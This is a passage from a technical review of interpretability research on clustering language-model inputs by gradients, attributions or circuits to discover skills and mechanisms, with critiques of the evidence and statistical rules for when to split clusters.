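1. A model that has learned the *n* most common skills still has extra loss on samples that need the rest. Adding up their frequencies gives an extra loss proportional to *n*^−α.
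2. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size *N*, so the extra loss is proportional to *N*^−α.

This makes α measurable. The estimate of 0.083 given earlier is the exponent with which the loss fell across six Pythia models. Michaud and colleagues excluded the seventh and largest model because it did not fit the trend. If each cluster corresponds to a skill, a log-log plot of cluster size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08.

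The measured slope was −1.24. To get it, Michaud and colleagues drew one curve for each of many numbers of clusters and measured the slope of the curves' outer edge between ranks 100 and 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, which makes the result compatible with the theory. But 0.2 is large compared with the quantity that the theory is about:

| Slope | Implied α | Fall in extra loss when model size doubles |
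|---|---|---|
| −1.04 (measured, plus 0.2) | 0.04 | 3% |
| −1.08 (expected) | 0.083 | 6% |
| −1.24 (measured) | 0.24 | 15% |
| −1.44 (measured, minus 0.2) | 0.44 | 26% |

The measurement is therefore compatible with models that improve very slowly with size and with models that improve several times faster. The error may also exceed 0.2. In the artificial dataset with 500 known subtasks, the method measured a slope of −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. Nobody knows whether the method makes the same error on language, but if it does, the true slope would be around −1.5 and the prediction would fail.

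The sample was also small for this purpose. Assuming the theory's figures and a loss cutoff that treats all skills alike, 10,000 samples would include between 5 and 12 uses of the 100th most common skill, depending on how many skills the model has learned, and at most one use of the 1,000th. Much of the fitted range therefore consists of skills with too few samples to form a cluster. Gordon and colleagues clustered 780,000 tokens by susceptibility, and a sample of that size would include at least 35 uses of the 1,000th skill.

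Some of the curves also sagged in the middle and dropped steeply at the end, whereas a power law would give a straight line. To test whether the clustering could have caused this, Michaud and colleagues compared the curves with those from their simulated gradients, in which each subtask's samples were scattered around a random centre. The simulation that most resembled the real curves used 1,000 dimensions and noise with twice the spread of the centres. At that noise level, two samples from the same subtask have an average cosine similarity of only 0.2.

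So noisy clustering can bend the curves even if the underlying sizes follow an exact power law. This answers one objection to the theory, but it also weakens the evidence for it. The simulation used only subtasks whose sizes followed a power law, so it did not test whether another distribution would produce the same curves. Michaud and colleagues call the agreement very rough and suggest repeating the measurement with better clustering, more samples and more clusters.

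### A circuit for every cluster

Marks and colleagues added the step that was missing in 2023, which was to trace a circuit for each cluster. They tried several records of the model's internal processing as the basis for clustering:

- the activations of the residual stream, attention blocks or MLP blocks
- the activations of sparse autoencoder features
- estimated effects of ablating components on the log-probability of the next token
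- gradients, as in the earlier study

Texts differ in length, so they either used only the last few positions before the predicted token or added up the values over all positions.

For each cluster, Marks and colleagues then estimated how much setting each sparse autoencoder feature to zero would change the log-probability of the correct token. They averaged the effects over the texts in the cluster and kept the features and connections whose average exceeded a cutoff. This produced thousands of circuits with hardly any human involvement, and they put all of them online.

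The number of circuits is weak evidence of the number of mechanisms, because the procedure would produce a circuit for almost any group of texts. Even in a random group, some features have a larger average effect than others. A researcher has to inspect or test a circuit to know whether it explains its cluster.

Marks and colleagues labelled every feature in two of the circuits, one for continuing number sequences and one for predicting "to" before a verb, and found that each combined distinct mechanisms. The number-sequence circuit contained features for succession (going from "3" to "4") and for induction. Other researchers had already found attention heads with these functions by starting from chosen tasks. This agreement is the best evidence that the pipeline can find real mechanisms, since nobody set it up to look for either one.

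The paper's measurements come from tasks that the researchers chose by hand. For subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Crowdworkers gave features from one agreement circuit an average interpretability rating of 62 out of 100, compared with 53 for random features. The paper has no such figures for the clusters' circuits, and it describes evaluating the clusters and their circuits as an important open problem.

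A circuit can be easy to read and still explain little. To get an agreement circuit small enough to label, Marks and colleagues raised the cutoff until 86 features and error terms were left. This circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it recovered about a fifth of the model's performance. They also used high cutoffs for the two labelled cluster circuits but gave no faithfulness scores for them, so readers cannot tell how much of the model's predictions those circuits account for.

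### Later attempts to find skills

By 2026, methods for discovering skills from a model's internals had been criticized on the grounds that the units they find often do not correspond to interpretable skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* makes this criticism without new measurements, citing Michaud and colleagues, who had reported that some clusters were incoherent. This is a fair reading of the 2023 results, but it doesn't establish what share of the clusters were incoherent.

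The paper that made the criticism instead used 91 tasks designed for the study. Fifty-three were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The paper tracked models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through training and recorded when each model learned each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

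They also represented each task by a vector taken from inside the model. This was either the average output of a few attention heads that mattered for the task or the average residual stream after one layer, whichever worked better for that model. Tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves. Using only these similarities, the researchers predicted the learning curve of a chained task they had left out, and the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variance, depending on the model. A model's internals therefore contain information about which skills belong together. But each vector is an average over prompts for a known task, so this experiment cannot reveal a skill nobody has thought of.

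Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, returned to discovery, using the history of training as well as the finished model. They trained a three-layer transformer to write numbers in English words, so that "346" becomes "three hundred forty six", and saved it at many points during training. For each layer, they then estimated how much the training between two saved points had helped each prediction:

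*P*(*e*, *t*) ≈ Λₜ ∇*L*ₑ · ∇*L*_train

Here *e* is a prediction, *t* is an interval between saved checkpoints, and Λₜ is the total learning rate over that interval. The dot product compares the gradient for one prediction with the gradient for the whole training set. It is positive if a training step that lowers the overall loss also lowers the loss on that prediction.

The result is a table with predictions as rows and intervals as columns. Here is an example with invented numbers:

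| Prediction | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Two patterns, (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 3), reproduce the whole table. A uses the first, B uses the second and C uses both. Minniti and colleagues look for patterns of this kind, requiring each prediction to use a pattern fully or not at all. This avoids a weakness of ordinary clustering, which would have to put C with A, with B or in a group of its own. But the columns are points in training, not components, so two mechanisms that the model learned at the same time could end up in one pattern.

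The method found 13 candidate units. Minniti and colleagues used them to build a simpler model with 36% as many parameters as the original, and fitted it to the original's internal updates. The simpler model predicted the same next word as the original 85% of the time. About six of the 39 small parts that write to its output are active on a typical prediction. For 23 of the 39, a description with one or two properties, such as the word's position or the word before it, predicted well when the part would be active on new examples.

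These measurements are more thorough than those in either earlier study, but they come from a much easier setting. Number names follow a short, known set of rules, and the model had only 300 numbers to learn from. The number of units also depends on when the search stops. It stopped when another pattern would have explained less than 3% of the variation in its layer, and a finer analysis used 22 patterns. Deleting the signals between units damaged the simpler model, but this does not show that the original transformer depends on the same signals. Minniti and colleagues say they have not tested the approach on natural language or large models, and that others still need to check whether the units are stable across training runs.

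### Larger models

Several studies from 2026 cluster information from models with billions of parameters, though none of them groups free text by importance vectors. Katzy and colleagues used the largest models of these studies, the StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, and tested them on real Java files. They chose 11 kinds of prediction in advance, such as variable names, closing brackets and line endings. Two of the 11 were included for comparison, one with gaps at random places in the code and the other with random tokens instead of code.

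The researchers clustered each head's attention patterns separately, giving every prediction one label per head. Some clusters showed the patterns of known types of head, such as the diagonal stripes of induction heads. Others contained square shapes that the researchers had not seen in earlier work and did not find when the input was random tokens.

They then trained a classifier to judge from these labels whether the model's prediction was right. Half of the predictions were right, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The classifier's accuracy was between 55% and 70%, depending on the task, and was highest for line endings in the largest model. Its accuracy on variable names was 55 to 60%, hardly better than on gaps at random places.

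When Katzy and colleagues switched off a few of the heads that the classifier relied on most, the predictions improved. Out of 2,000 predictions about line endings in the largest model, this corrected 271 more than it spoiled. Switching off too many heads made every correct prediction wrong. These experiments show that some of the heads affect the output, which the attention patterns alone could not show. But half of the 2,000 predictions were mistakes by design, so the gain would be smaller on a task that the model usually gets right. The researchers say that their method identifies patterns and places worth studying, not mechanisms.

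Rai and colleagues clustered importance vectors from models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using mixtures of known tasks. They tested one mixture of different tasks on each of the three models they studied, and every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The procedure therefore still works in the larger models when the differences between prompts are large. In GPT-2 small, it produced four clusters of IOI prompts and three of repeated sequences. This separation is weak evidence about mechanisms, because IOI sentences and repeated sequences are worded so differently that clustering the text would probably separate them too.

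Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, kept the prompt fixed and clustered the model's answers instead. They drew 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. A separate model turned the meaning of each answer into one vector. A second vector recorded how much each feature that was active on the question contributed to the answer's logits, averaged over the answer's tokens. The clustering then minimised

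*H* + β[γ*D*_meaning + (1 − γ)*D*_contribution]

*H* is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which tends to rise with the number of clusters. The two *D* terms are the average distances from the answers to their cluster centres. A larger β therefore gives more clusters, and γ sets the weight of meaning relative to feature contributions.

One question was "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'" With a low β, the answers fell into three clusters. One had solo singers with the song title in bold, another had solo singers without the bold title, and the third had bands with some extra description. The model invented many different singers, whose names varied widely within each cluster. So by this measure, the largest differences in the model's processing were differences of style. This may be partly due to the averaging, since most tokens in a full-sentence answer have nothing to do with who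 the singer was.

To test the clusters, Cho and colleagues took the most typical answer in each one, selected the 5 or 10 features that contributed most to it, and varied their strength between zero and double the original value. They then measured whether the logits of the answers in the cluster moved in the expected direction. The rank correlation between the change in strength and its effect was between 0.20 and 0.35, depending on the settings. It was between 0.10 and 0.22 with features from a random answer in the same cluster, and close to zero with clusters based on meaning alone.

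So answers with the same meaning do not necessarily depend on the same features, and taking the features into account gives more useful groups. But the correlations are modest, and part of the result follows from the clustering method. It groups answers that similar features contribute to, so if the estimated contributions are accurate, changing those features should affect all the answers in a group.

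### Collections of attribution graphs

Attribution graphs could provide the same kind of data for ordinary text, because each one lists the features that led to a prediction. Researchers have begun to produce them in bulk. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a trial with 1,000 short Wikipedia passages and the model Gemma-2-2B. The researchers' software labelled the graphs, and GPT-5.4 then rated how interesting each one was. The researchers reviewed the top 10 by hand and considered two of them interesting.

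In one example, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and the model predicted "Fork". Many features related to rivers were active, although the prompt doesn't mention water. The model's longer continuation was "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. In the other, the prompt named a film that had won "the Academy Award for Best", and each category that the model was likely to predict had its own group of features.

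The trial left out predictions that the model was nearly certain about, the only ones that Michaud and colleagues kept. This made the second example possible, because a confident prediction has no close rivals to compare. The trial rated each graph separately and did not look for groups of similar graphs, so it would have missed a mechanism that appeared in 50 unremarkable graphs. *ADAG* also works through a whole dataset of graphs, for questions about capital cities, but it forms 64 groups of features rather than groups of graphs.

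Krampis's *AutoCircuit*, an undated project plan with no results, comes closer to clustering inputs. It proposes collecting graphs for thousands of prompts on facts, arithmetic and language, simplifying them, and searching for subgraphs that recur across prompts. The team would then change the features in each subgraph to see whether the output responds as expected. The plan lists false positives as the main risk, and the team would require several independent confirmations before accepting a circuit.

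## Clusters found within a single task

Sentences written for a single task are much more alike than passages of ordinary text, and the researcher who wrote them knows exactly how they differ. If the circuits the model uses for them still form separate clusters, the model may be solving the same problem in several ways. But the clusters may also just reflect the remaining differences in the text.

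### The same prompts in three models

In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, the February 2026 version of the IOI study introduced earlier, Franco, Tassis and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. The 3,000 prompts combine 15 wordings with two name orders, ABBA (the right answer is the first name in the sentence) and BABA (it is the second). The researchers then clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance, separately for each model.

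The circuits in GPT-2 small split mainly by name order, with one group for ABBA and another for BABA. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped by wording and showed little sign of a split by name order. Gemma-2 2B's circuits tended to separate by name order, but not cleanly, and several clusters mixed both orders and wordings.

The paper also gives the average distance between circuits for prompts of the same type, divided by the average for all prompts. A value of 1 means that circuits for prompts of the same type are, on average, no more similar than circuits for prompts in general.

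| Prompts with the same | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name order (ABBA, BABA) | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.98 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Wording (average of 15) | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Wording (lowest to highest) | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.94 to 0.99 |

These differences are smaller than the term "separate groups" suggests. About half of all pairs of prompts have the same name order. In GPT-2 small these pairs average 0.97, so the other half must average about 1.03. Suppose every circuit has 150 entries and two circuits with the same name order share 50 of them, which is a distance of 0.80. Two circuits with different name orders would then share about 39. Most of the variation between circuits is therefore within the two groups. Sharing the same wording also brings GPT-2's circuits closer together, by about as much as sharing the same name order, so wording matters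 too even though the circuits split by name order.

In all three models, the clusters were clearer when the record listed connections instead of components, and clearest when it also included the directions that carry the signals. Different wordings mostly use the same heads and MLP blocks, so a list of components makes their circuits look alike. Their connections differ more, and the directions differ most.

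### What head 9.9 receives

To find out what separates the two groups in GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues compared the most typical circuit from each. For every head, they added up the incoming signals separately at the position it attends from and the position it attends to, then compared these sums between the two circuits using cosine similarity.

Some heads, such as head 5.9, received nearly the same signals in both the ABBA and BABA circuits (the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). In other cases, different heads did similar work. For example, the signals head 3.2 received in the BABA circuit closely matched those head 4.7 received in the ABBA circuit. Head 9.9 is a name mover head, which copies the answer to the output, and it did this in both circuits while receiving different signals. Between the two circuits, the signals at the position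 it attends from had a negative cosine similarity, and those at the position it attends to had a similarity near zero.

The typical BABA prompt was "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The circuit works as follows:

1. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair".
2. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to".
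3. Head 9.9 matches the two signals, attends from "to" to "Kelly" and copies the name to the output.

This can't work for the typical ABBA prompt, "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", because "Justin" is the first item in its pair. Here, head 0.9 marks "Justin" with a signal labelled "structural or sequence-completing token", and heads 0.11 and 1.9 add similar signals. Head 8.6 again writes a signal at the final "to", but its label describes tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element. Head 9.9 then attends to "Justin".

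GPT-2 small's circuits for the two name orders partly overlap. In both, the same five MLP blocks mark the answer as a proper noun, and a matching signal at "to" helps head 9.9 find it.

A table of heads would not show the difference at head 9.9, because that head is present in both circuits. Adding connections would not show it either, since head 8.6 sends a signal to head 9.9 in both. A table of heads would also show heads 3.2 and 4.7 as a difference between the circuits, although they receive similar information. The most detailed of the three records lists the directions a signal uses but not its sign, so if a component wrote +2 along a direction on one prompt and −2 on another, the entries would be identical.

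It is less clear that the two circuits are different mechanisms. A single mechanism could store the position of the answer as one number, say +1 for the first name and −1 for the second, and head 9.9 could attend to whichever name matches. The signals for the two orders would then be opposite, including at the name itself. They are partly opposite, but their similarity at the name was near zero. The two circuits also use different heads to mark the position. These results favour two mechanisms, but they come from comparing one typical circuit from each group. A more direct test would remove the "second item" signals from many prompts and check whether accuracy falls only on the BABA ones.

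### Wording or mechanism

Several facts suggest that the clusters reflect more than the text of the prompts, which the researchers built from templates. All three models received the same prompts, but their clusters differed, whereas clusters based only on the text would be the same in every model. The answers can't explain the clusters, since the names vary within each wording and each order. Vocabulary can't explain the split in GPT-2 small, because the ABBA and BABA prompts use the same words. None of the three records includes token positions, so moving a name would separate two circuits only if the model also used different components or signals.

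The differences between models are not conclusive, however, because a model's design affects how its circuits reflect the text. GPT-2 adds position information to the residual stream at the start, where the tracing method, ACC++, can pick it up as a signal. Pythia and Gemma-2 instead handle position inside each attention head, by rotating the vectors that the head compares. This difference alone could make name order more visible in GPT-2's circuits.

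The text explanation predicts that clusters will match templates, so the match is not evidence against it. The improvement with finer detail is ambiguous, because a finer record could capture more of the mechanism or more of the text. The earlier finding that ablating ACC++ signals does more damage than ablating random ones shows that the model relies on those signals, but not that two clusters use different mechanisms.

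One comparison in Pythia supports the text explanation. The researchers compared a wording in which two people "were working at" a place with one in which they "were commuting to" it. The typical circuits matched closely, and many of the same heads carried the same signals for different names and objects. The main difference was in head 4.5. In both circuits this head deals with the repeated name, but in the "commuting to" circuit it also acts on the word "to", which occurs twice in that prompt. According to the automatic labels, it marks the second "to" as coming before a noun phrase, which helps the model tell the two occurrences apart. The circuit has this extra part because the prompt has an extra "to". The model's computation does differ, but this looks more like one mechanism applied to an additional token than a second way of solving the task.

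The tracing threshold could also separate wordings artificially, because it falls as a prompt gets longer, from 0.167 at the fifteenth token to 0.125 at the twentieth. A weight of 0.15 on the final token would therefore be part of the circuit for a 20-token prompt but not for a 15-token one, even if the head did the same thing in both. Swapping the two names does not change the prompt's length if each name is a single token, so this problem affects Pythia's clusters more than the main split in GPT-2 small.

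The split by name order in GPT-2 small is the best evidence of different mechanisms, because the inputs in its clusters differ least in text and the researchers traced the split to specific signals. The wording clusters in Pythia are weaker evidence. Circuits in Gemma-2 2B vary, but neither wording nor name order explains much of the variation.

### How reliable the signal labels are

Descriptions such as "second item in a parallel pair" came from an automatic procedure, which Franco and colleagues applied to the signals from 100 IOI prompts in each model:

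1. Search 10,000 texts from the Pile for the pairs of tokens on which the signal is strongest, and keep the top 40 passages.
2. Ask a language model to write one short description of what these passages have in common.
3. Mix the top 20 passages with 20 random ones, and ask a language model acting as judge whether the description fits each passage.
4. Count the signal as interpretable if the judge accepts the description significantly more often for the top passages than for the random ones, after a correction for testing many signals.

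By this standard, 63% of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The judge's median accuracy in telling top passages from random ones was 70%, 65% and 60% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Sparse autoencoder features scored 76% in earlier work with a similar procedure.

The standard is fairly lenient. The median scores for GPT-2 small correspond to a judge deciding that a description fits about 17 of the 20 top passages and about 8 of the 20 random ones. A gap this large would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.004, so the signal would pass even though its description also fits 40% of random passages. The researchers say that the test separates signal from noise and does not measure how good a description is.

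No human checked the descriptions. The language model that writes a description and the one that judges it may both be biased towards patterns that are easy to put into words, so a description could pass even if it misses what the signal does. The search also looks for pairs of tokens that a signal connects directly, so the procedure may badly describe signals that work by drawing attention away from competing tokens. The researchers think this could skew the descriptions towards simple features of vocabulary and grammar, which is a particular problem when the question is whether the clusters reflect anything beyond the text.

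The test also scores each description only on its own signal. The labels for head 8.6 in the two GPT-2 circuits both refer to parallel structures, so each might fit the other's signal equally well. Scoring each description on the other signal's passages would test this. For now, the cosine similarities provide better evidence than the labels do that head 9.9 receives different information.

### One circuit or several

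In their February abstract, Franco and colleagues wrote that there is "no single circuit for IOI in any model" and that different templates systematically lead to different mechanisms. This was too strong for Gemma-2 2B, whose circuits hardly depend on the template. In the later version, they dropped the word "Highly" from the title and the claim about every model from the abstract. They now report that the circuits form well-defined clusters and that heads receive different signals in different clusters. They still conclude that the model has distinct mechanisms for finding the right name. The newer wording fits GPT-2 small well, but "well-defined" is still generous for Gemma-2 2B.

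Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit for one variant of a task works on another, which gives a check on the clusters that does not depend on ACC++. In GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs of IOI variants had circuits that worked in both directions. One pair was ABBA and BABA, so at least one of those two circuits must have done worse on the other name order than that order's own circuit did. This agrees with the clusters, but the difference may have been small, since it only had to exceed sampling noise.

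Other tasks gave different results. For continuing a repeated list, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in all nine pairs, which suggests a single mechanism. For recalling which object is in which box, the circuits changed gradually with the object's position in the list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. The circuits of neighbouring positions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and last. A clustering algorithm could divide these prompts into groups, but the gradual change would make the boundaries somewhat arbitrary.

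These tests also show that the overlap between two circuits is a weak guide to whether one can replace the other. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.54 for pairs in which either circuit could replace the other, 0.55 for pairs in which only one could, and 0.45 for pairs in which neither could. Overlap helps identify the pairs in which neither could, but does not distinguish the other two kinds.

Clustering within a task seems to detect large differences between mechanisms but not subtle ones. Rai and colleagues clustered mixed prompts from the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other variant. All of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99% of the box prompts landed in clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. For the remaining pairs, the circuits from the clusters were not consistently better separated than circuits from random splits.

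Some apparent differences between prompts may come from how a circuit handles token positions. A connection's positive effects at some positions can cancel its negative effects at others when the scores are added up. To measure how much this matters, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, ranked GPT-2 small's connections on IOI with and without this cancellation. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. Adding up scores can also favour connections with small effects at many positions over those with a large effect at one.

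Keeping positions separate creates a new problem, because the fifth token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore label parts of each prompt by their role. The subject of "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" is "war", and in another prompt it could be "Black Plague", which takes up more tokens. With these labels, one circuit can cover prompts of different lengths, and these circuits had a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than ones that ignored position. This is some evidence for a single circuit, since prompts that seem to need different circuits may use the same one at different positions. But the method still averages over prompts, so it could combine two mechanisms undetected.

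The number of circuits also depends on the scoring method. Li and Subramani found that the same heads and MLP blocks recur on most inputs of a task, which suggests one circuit with some variation. But on average, only 38.5% of the components in an input's circuit appeared in the circuits of all 1,000 inputs. The circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task had a Jaccard similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the circuits that one method found for two different tasks. Changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did, so two sets of prompts should at least be scored with the same method before anyone concludes that they use different circuits.

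Wu and Barez found small circuits for single questions, but this does not settle the matter either, because those circuits could all be parts of one larger mechanism.

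## Splitting clusters into subclusters

A cluster from ordinary text can be broad. For example, a cluster of numbered lists may include inputs for which the model finds the next number in several different ways. The first round of clustering can miss these differences because they are small compared with the differences between lists and other kinds of text. Clustering the inputs in that cluster again may separate them, but an algorithm can divide any set of inputs, even one without meaningful subgroups, so the researcher also needs a rule for when to stop.

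### The recursive procedure

The procedure takes one cluster at a time:

1. Score the components again, with replacement values from other members of the cluster instead of from the whole sample.
2. Subtract the cluster's own column means from the new scores.
3. Drop the components whose scores hardly vary within the cluster.
4. Cluster the remaining scores, usually into two groups.
5. Test whether the groups differ by more than an arbitrary split would.
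6. If they do, repeat the procedure on each group. If they don't, keep the cluster whole and stop there.

To see what the second step does, take a sample of eight prompts with invented scores. Four are name sentences that depend only on head A, with a score of 2. The other four continue a list of numbers:

| Prompt | Head A | Head B | Head C | Head D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
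| N2 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| N3 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| N4 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

All four number prompts rely mostly on head B, but N1 and N2 also use head C, while N3 and N4 use head D. After subtracting the means over all eight prompts, N1 has a cosine similarity of 1.00 with N2 and 0.90 with N3, so the number prompts look like one group. After subtracting the means over only the four number prompts, N1's similarity is 0.97 with N2 and −0.98 with N3.

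Subtracting means does not change straight-line distances, so methods that use these distances depend on the other steps. If head B sends the same signal on every number prompt, taking replacement values from inside the cluster lowers its score from about 2 to about 0. The third step then removes head B and any other component that has become uninformative. A real model may have thousands of such components, and their small errors can add up to a large distance.

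The new replacement values can also cause misleading splits. If the replacement value for a list at "Chapter 3" comes from a list at "Chapter 7", the components that carry the digit will get high scores. The next split may then separate threes from sevens, even if the model continues both lists in the same way.

No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on ordinary text. The closest is a variant that Rai and colleagues tried on their mixtures of known tasks. It repeatedly splits the cluster with the highest variance in two until it reaches a set number of clusters, using the original scores for every split.

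### Why cutting a tree lower is different

Hierarchical clustering produces nested groups, but cutting its tree at a lower height doesn't replace a separate splitting step. The algorithm computes the distances once, for the whole sample, and components that all members of a cluster share still count towards the distances inside it.

This can change which inputs look most alike. Suppose all the circuits in a cluster share 100 entries. Prompts P and Q each have one more entry, and these differ. Prompts R and S each have six more, of which four are the same. The Jaccard distances are:

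| Pair | With the shared entries | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2/102 = 0.02 | 2/2 = 1 |
| R and S | 4/108 = 0.04 | 4/8 = 0.5 |

The original tree merges P with Q before it merges R with S. A tree built from the recomputed distances merges R and S first, because P and Q share only what the whole cluster shares. Cutting the original tree lower can't show this.

### Why a split always seems to work

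Suppose the scores in a cluster follow a single bell curve with standard deviation σ, so there are no groups to find. Cutting the curve at its mean produces two halves, whose own means lie √(2/π)σ, or about 0.80σ, on either side of the overall mean. The variance between the halves is therefore

(2/π)σ² ≈ 0.64σ²

The split removes 64% of the variance, which looks very successful. Splitting each half at its best point removes about 68% of the remaining variance, which looks even better.

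The 64% applies only to the direction of the cut. By a formula in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016), the share of the total variance that the split removes is

(2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

where λ₁ is the variance along the direction of the cut and the other λs are the variances along the remaining directions. If λ₁ is 40% of the total, the split removes 25%.

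The resulting circuits can also look convincing. Suppose every input uses heads A and B together, and A's share of their combined contribution is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Splitting the inputs at the mean gives one group where A's average share is 0.58 and another where it is 0.42. A researcher who extracts a circuit from each group would find one in which A contributes more and one in which B does, although most inputs use the two heads about equally.

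Something similar may have happened in one experiment by Rai and colleagues. They combined prompts that use commas to list objects and boxes with prompts that use full stops, and set the algorithm to find two clusters. In both models they tested, it returned two clusters with equal numbers of each kind of prompt. The clusters may reflect some other difference, but the algorithm would have returned two even if there were none.

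### When to stop

The bell curve suggests a first stopping rule, which is to split a cluster only if the split works better than it would on data without groups. Statisticians often measure this with the cluster index:

CI = (sum of squares within the two groups) / (sum of squares in the whole cluster)

A lower cluster index means tighter groups. For a one-dimensional normal distribution, the best split into two gives an index of about 0.36. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) describes a test called SigClust, which fits a normal distribution to the data, draws many artificial datasets from it and splits each one in two. The real split counts as significant if its index is unusually low compared with those of the artificial splits.

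Kimes, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering*, extended the test to nested splits, for use on gene activity in tumours. They start at the top of the tree and test each split against a bell curve fitted only to the members of that cluster. The significance cutoff becomes stricter as clusters get smaller:

cutoff = α × (cluster size − 1) / (sample size − 1)

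With α = 0.05 and a sample of 1,001 inputs, a cluster of 101 inputs is split only if its p-value is at most 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false split in the whole tree at or below 5%. If a split is not significant, the procedure doesn't test any splits below it, because cutting a bell curve in two produces halves that are no longer bell-shaped, and a test on either half could be significant even if it contains no real subclusters.

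Importance scores may not follow a bell curve. In the earlier example of inputs spread evenly from "only A" to "only B", cutting the line in half gives an index of 0.25, well below 0.36. With enough inputs, SigClust would therefore report clusters where there is no gap. Algorithms such as G-means, which splits any cluster that does not fit a bell curve, have the same weakness. Tests of whether the data have more than one peak suit this case better, and *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), a paper on finding groups of stars, describes such tests.

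The choice of structureless data matters. For the gap statistic, Rai and colleagues used points scattered evenly through a box, which real scores rarely resemble. This may be partly why the gap statistic gave a median of 10 clusters for mixtures of only two or three task variants. The number of clusters also depended on the algorithm. For six IOI variants in Qwen2.5-7B, four versions of the method gave 3, 5, 6 and 7 clusters.

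Rare mechanisms cause the opposite error. Suppose 98% of a cluster follows a bell curve and the other 2% forms a separate group five standard deviations (σ) away. Separating the two groups would reduce the variance by about 0.49σ², while cutting through the middle of the majority would reduce it by about 0.77σ². An algorithm that minimises the sum of squares will therefore cut the majority in half and leave the rare group attached to one side. A density-based algorithm is more likely to find the rare group if it has enough members.

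A second rule is to require agreement between resamples. The researcher splits several random subsets of the cluster and checks whether the same inputs end up together. This helps detect arbitrary cuts through round clouds of points. In a two-dimensional cloud with equal spread in all directions, any direction is as good as another, so two cuts at random angles agree on only 75% of the inputs on average, where the lowest possible agreement is 50%. But if the cloud is long and thin, the cut will fall across its length near the middle in every resample, so the splits will agree well even though there are no groups.

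Clusters also need a minimum size, because fitting a distribution or estimating a circuit requires a certain number of inputs. Kimes and colleagues used a minimum of 10 in their simulations. Halving a sample of 10,000 inputs ten times would produce groups of about that size. Estimating a circuit by averaging scores will often require more than 10 inputs, because the scores for single inputs are noisy.

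Finally, the researcher should confirm the difference by ablating heads on new inputs, because the algorithm chose the groups to make the original scores differ. In the example with the number prompts, ablating head C should do more damage on prompts like N1 and N2, and ablating head D should do more damage on prompts like N3 and N4.

Even this does not prove there are two groups. In the bell-curve example, ablating head A would do more damage in the group where its average share is 0.58. The damage on individual inputs is more informative than the averages. If it falls into two ranges with few inputs between them, the split is probably real. If it varies smoothly, the inputs differ only in degree.

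These strict rules will sometimes merge separate mechanisms. *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024) notes that tests after clustering are most useful where a false cluster does more harm than a missed one. This is usually the case for circuits, because each false subcluster produces another circuit that somebody has to interpret.

### Clusters with more than one mechanism

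The two clusters in which Marks and colleagues found a mixture of mechanisms differ in how easily further splitting could separate them.

In one cluster, Pythia-70M predicts "to" before a verb, as in "They were excited to" and "They asked us to". The circuit first detects words that often lead to such a phrase, such as "remember" or "require". Then one route responds to words that "to" can follow directly, like "excited", and another to an object that comes in between, like "us". Both routes affect the output in the last layer and remain partly separate until then. Since they respond to different sentences, a second round of clustering could plausibly split the cluster in two. Marks and colleagues did not try this. A grammatical parser might produce the same two groups.

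The number-continuation cluster is harder to split, because its mechanisms work together on the same prediction. Attention features in the fourth layer perform succession for many different numbers and letters. Other features copy patterns, but each is narrow. One activates only when text that came before a "3" occurs again, as in "Chapter 3 … Chapter". Both kinds of feature feed into a feature in the last layer that promotes "4" in such lists.

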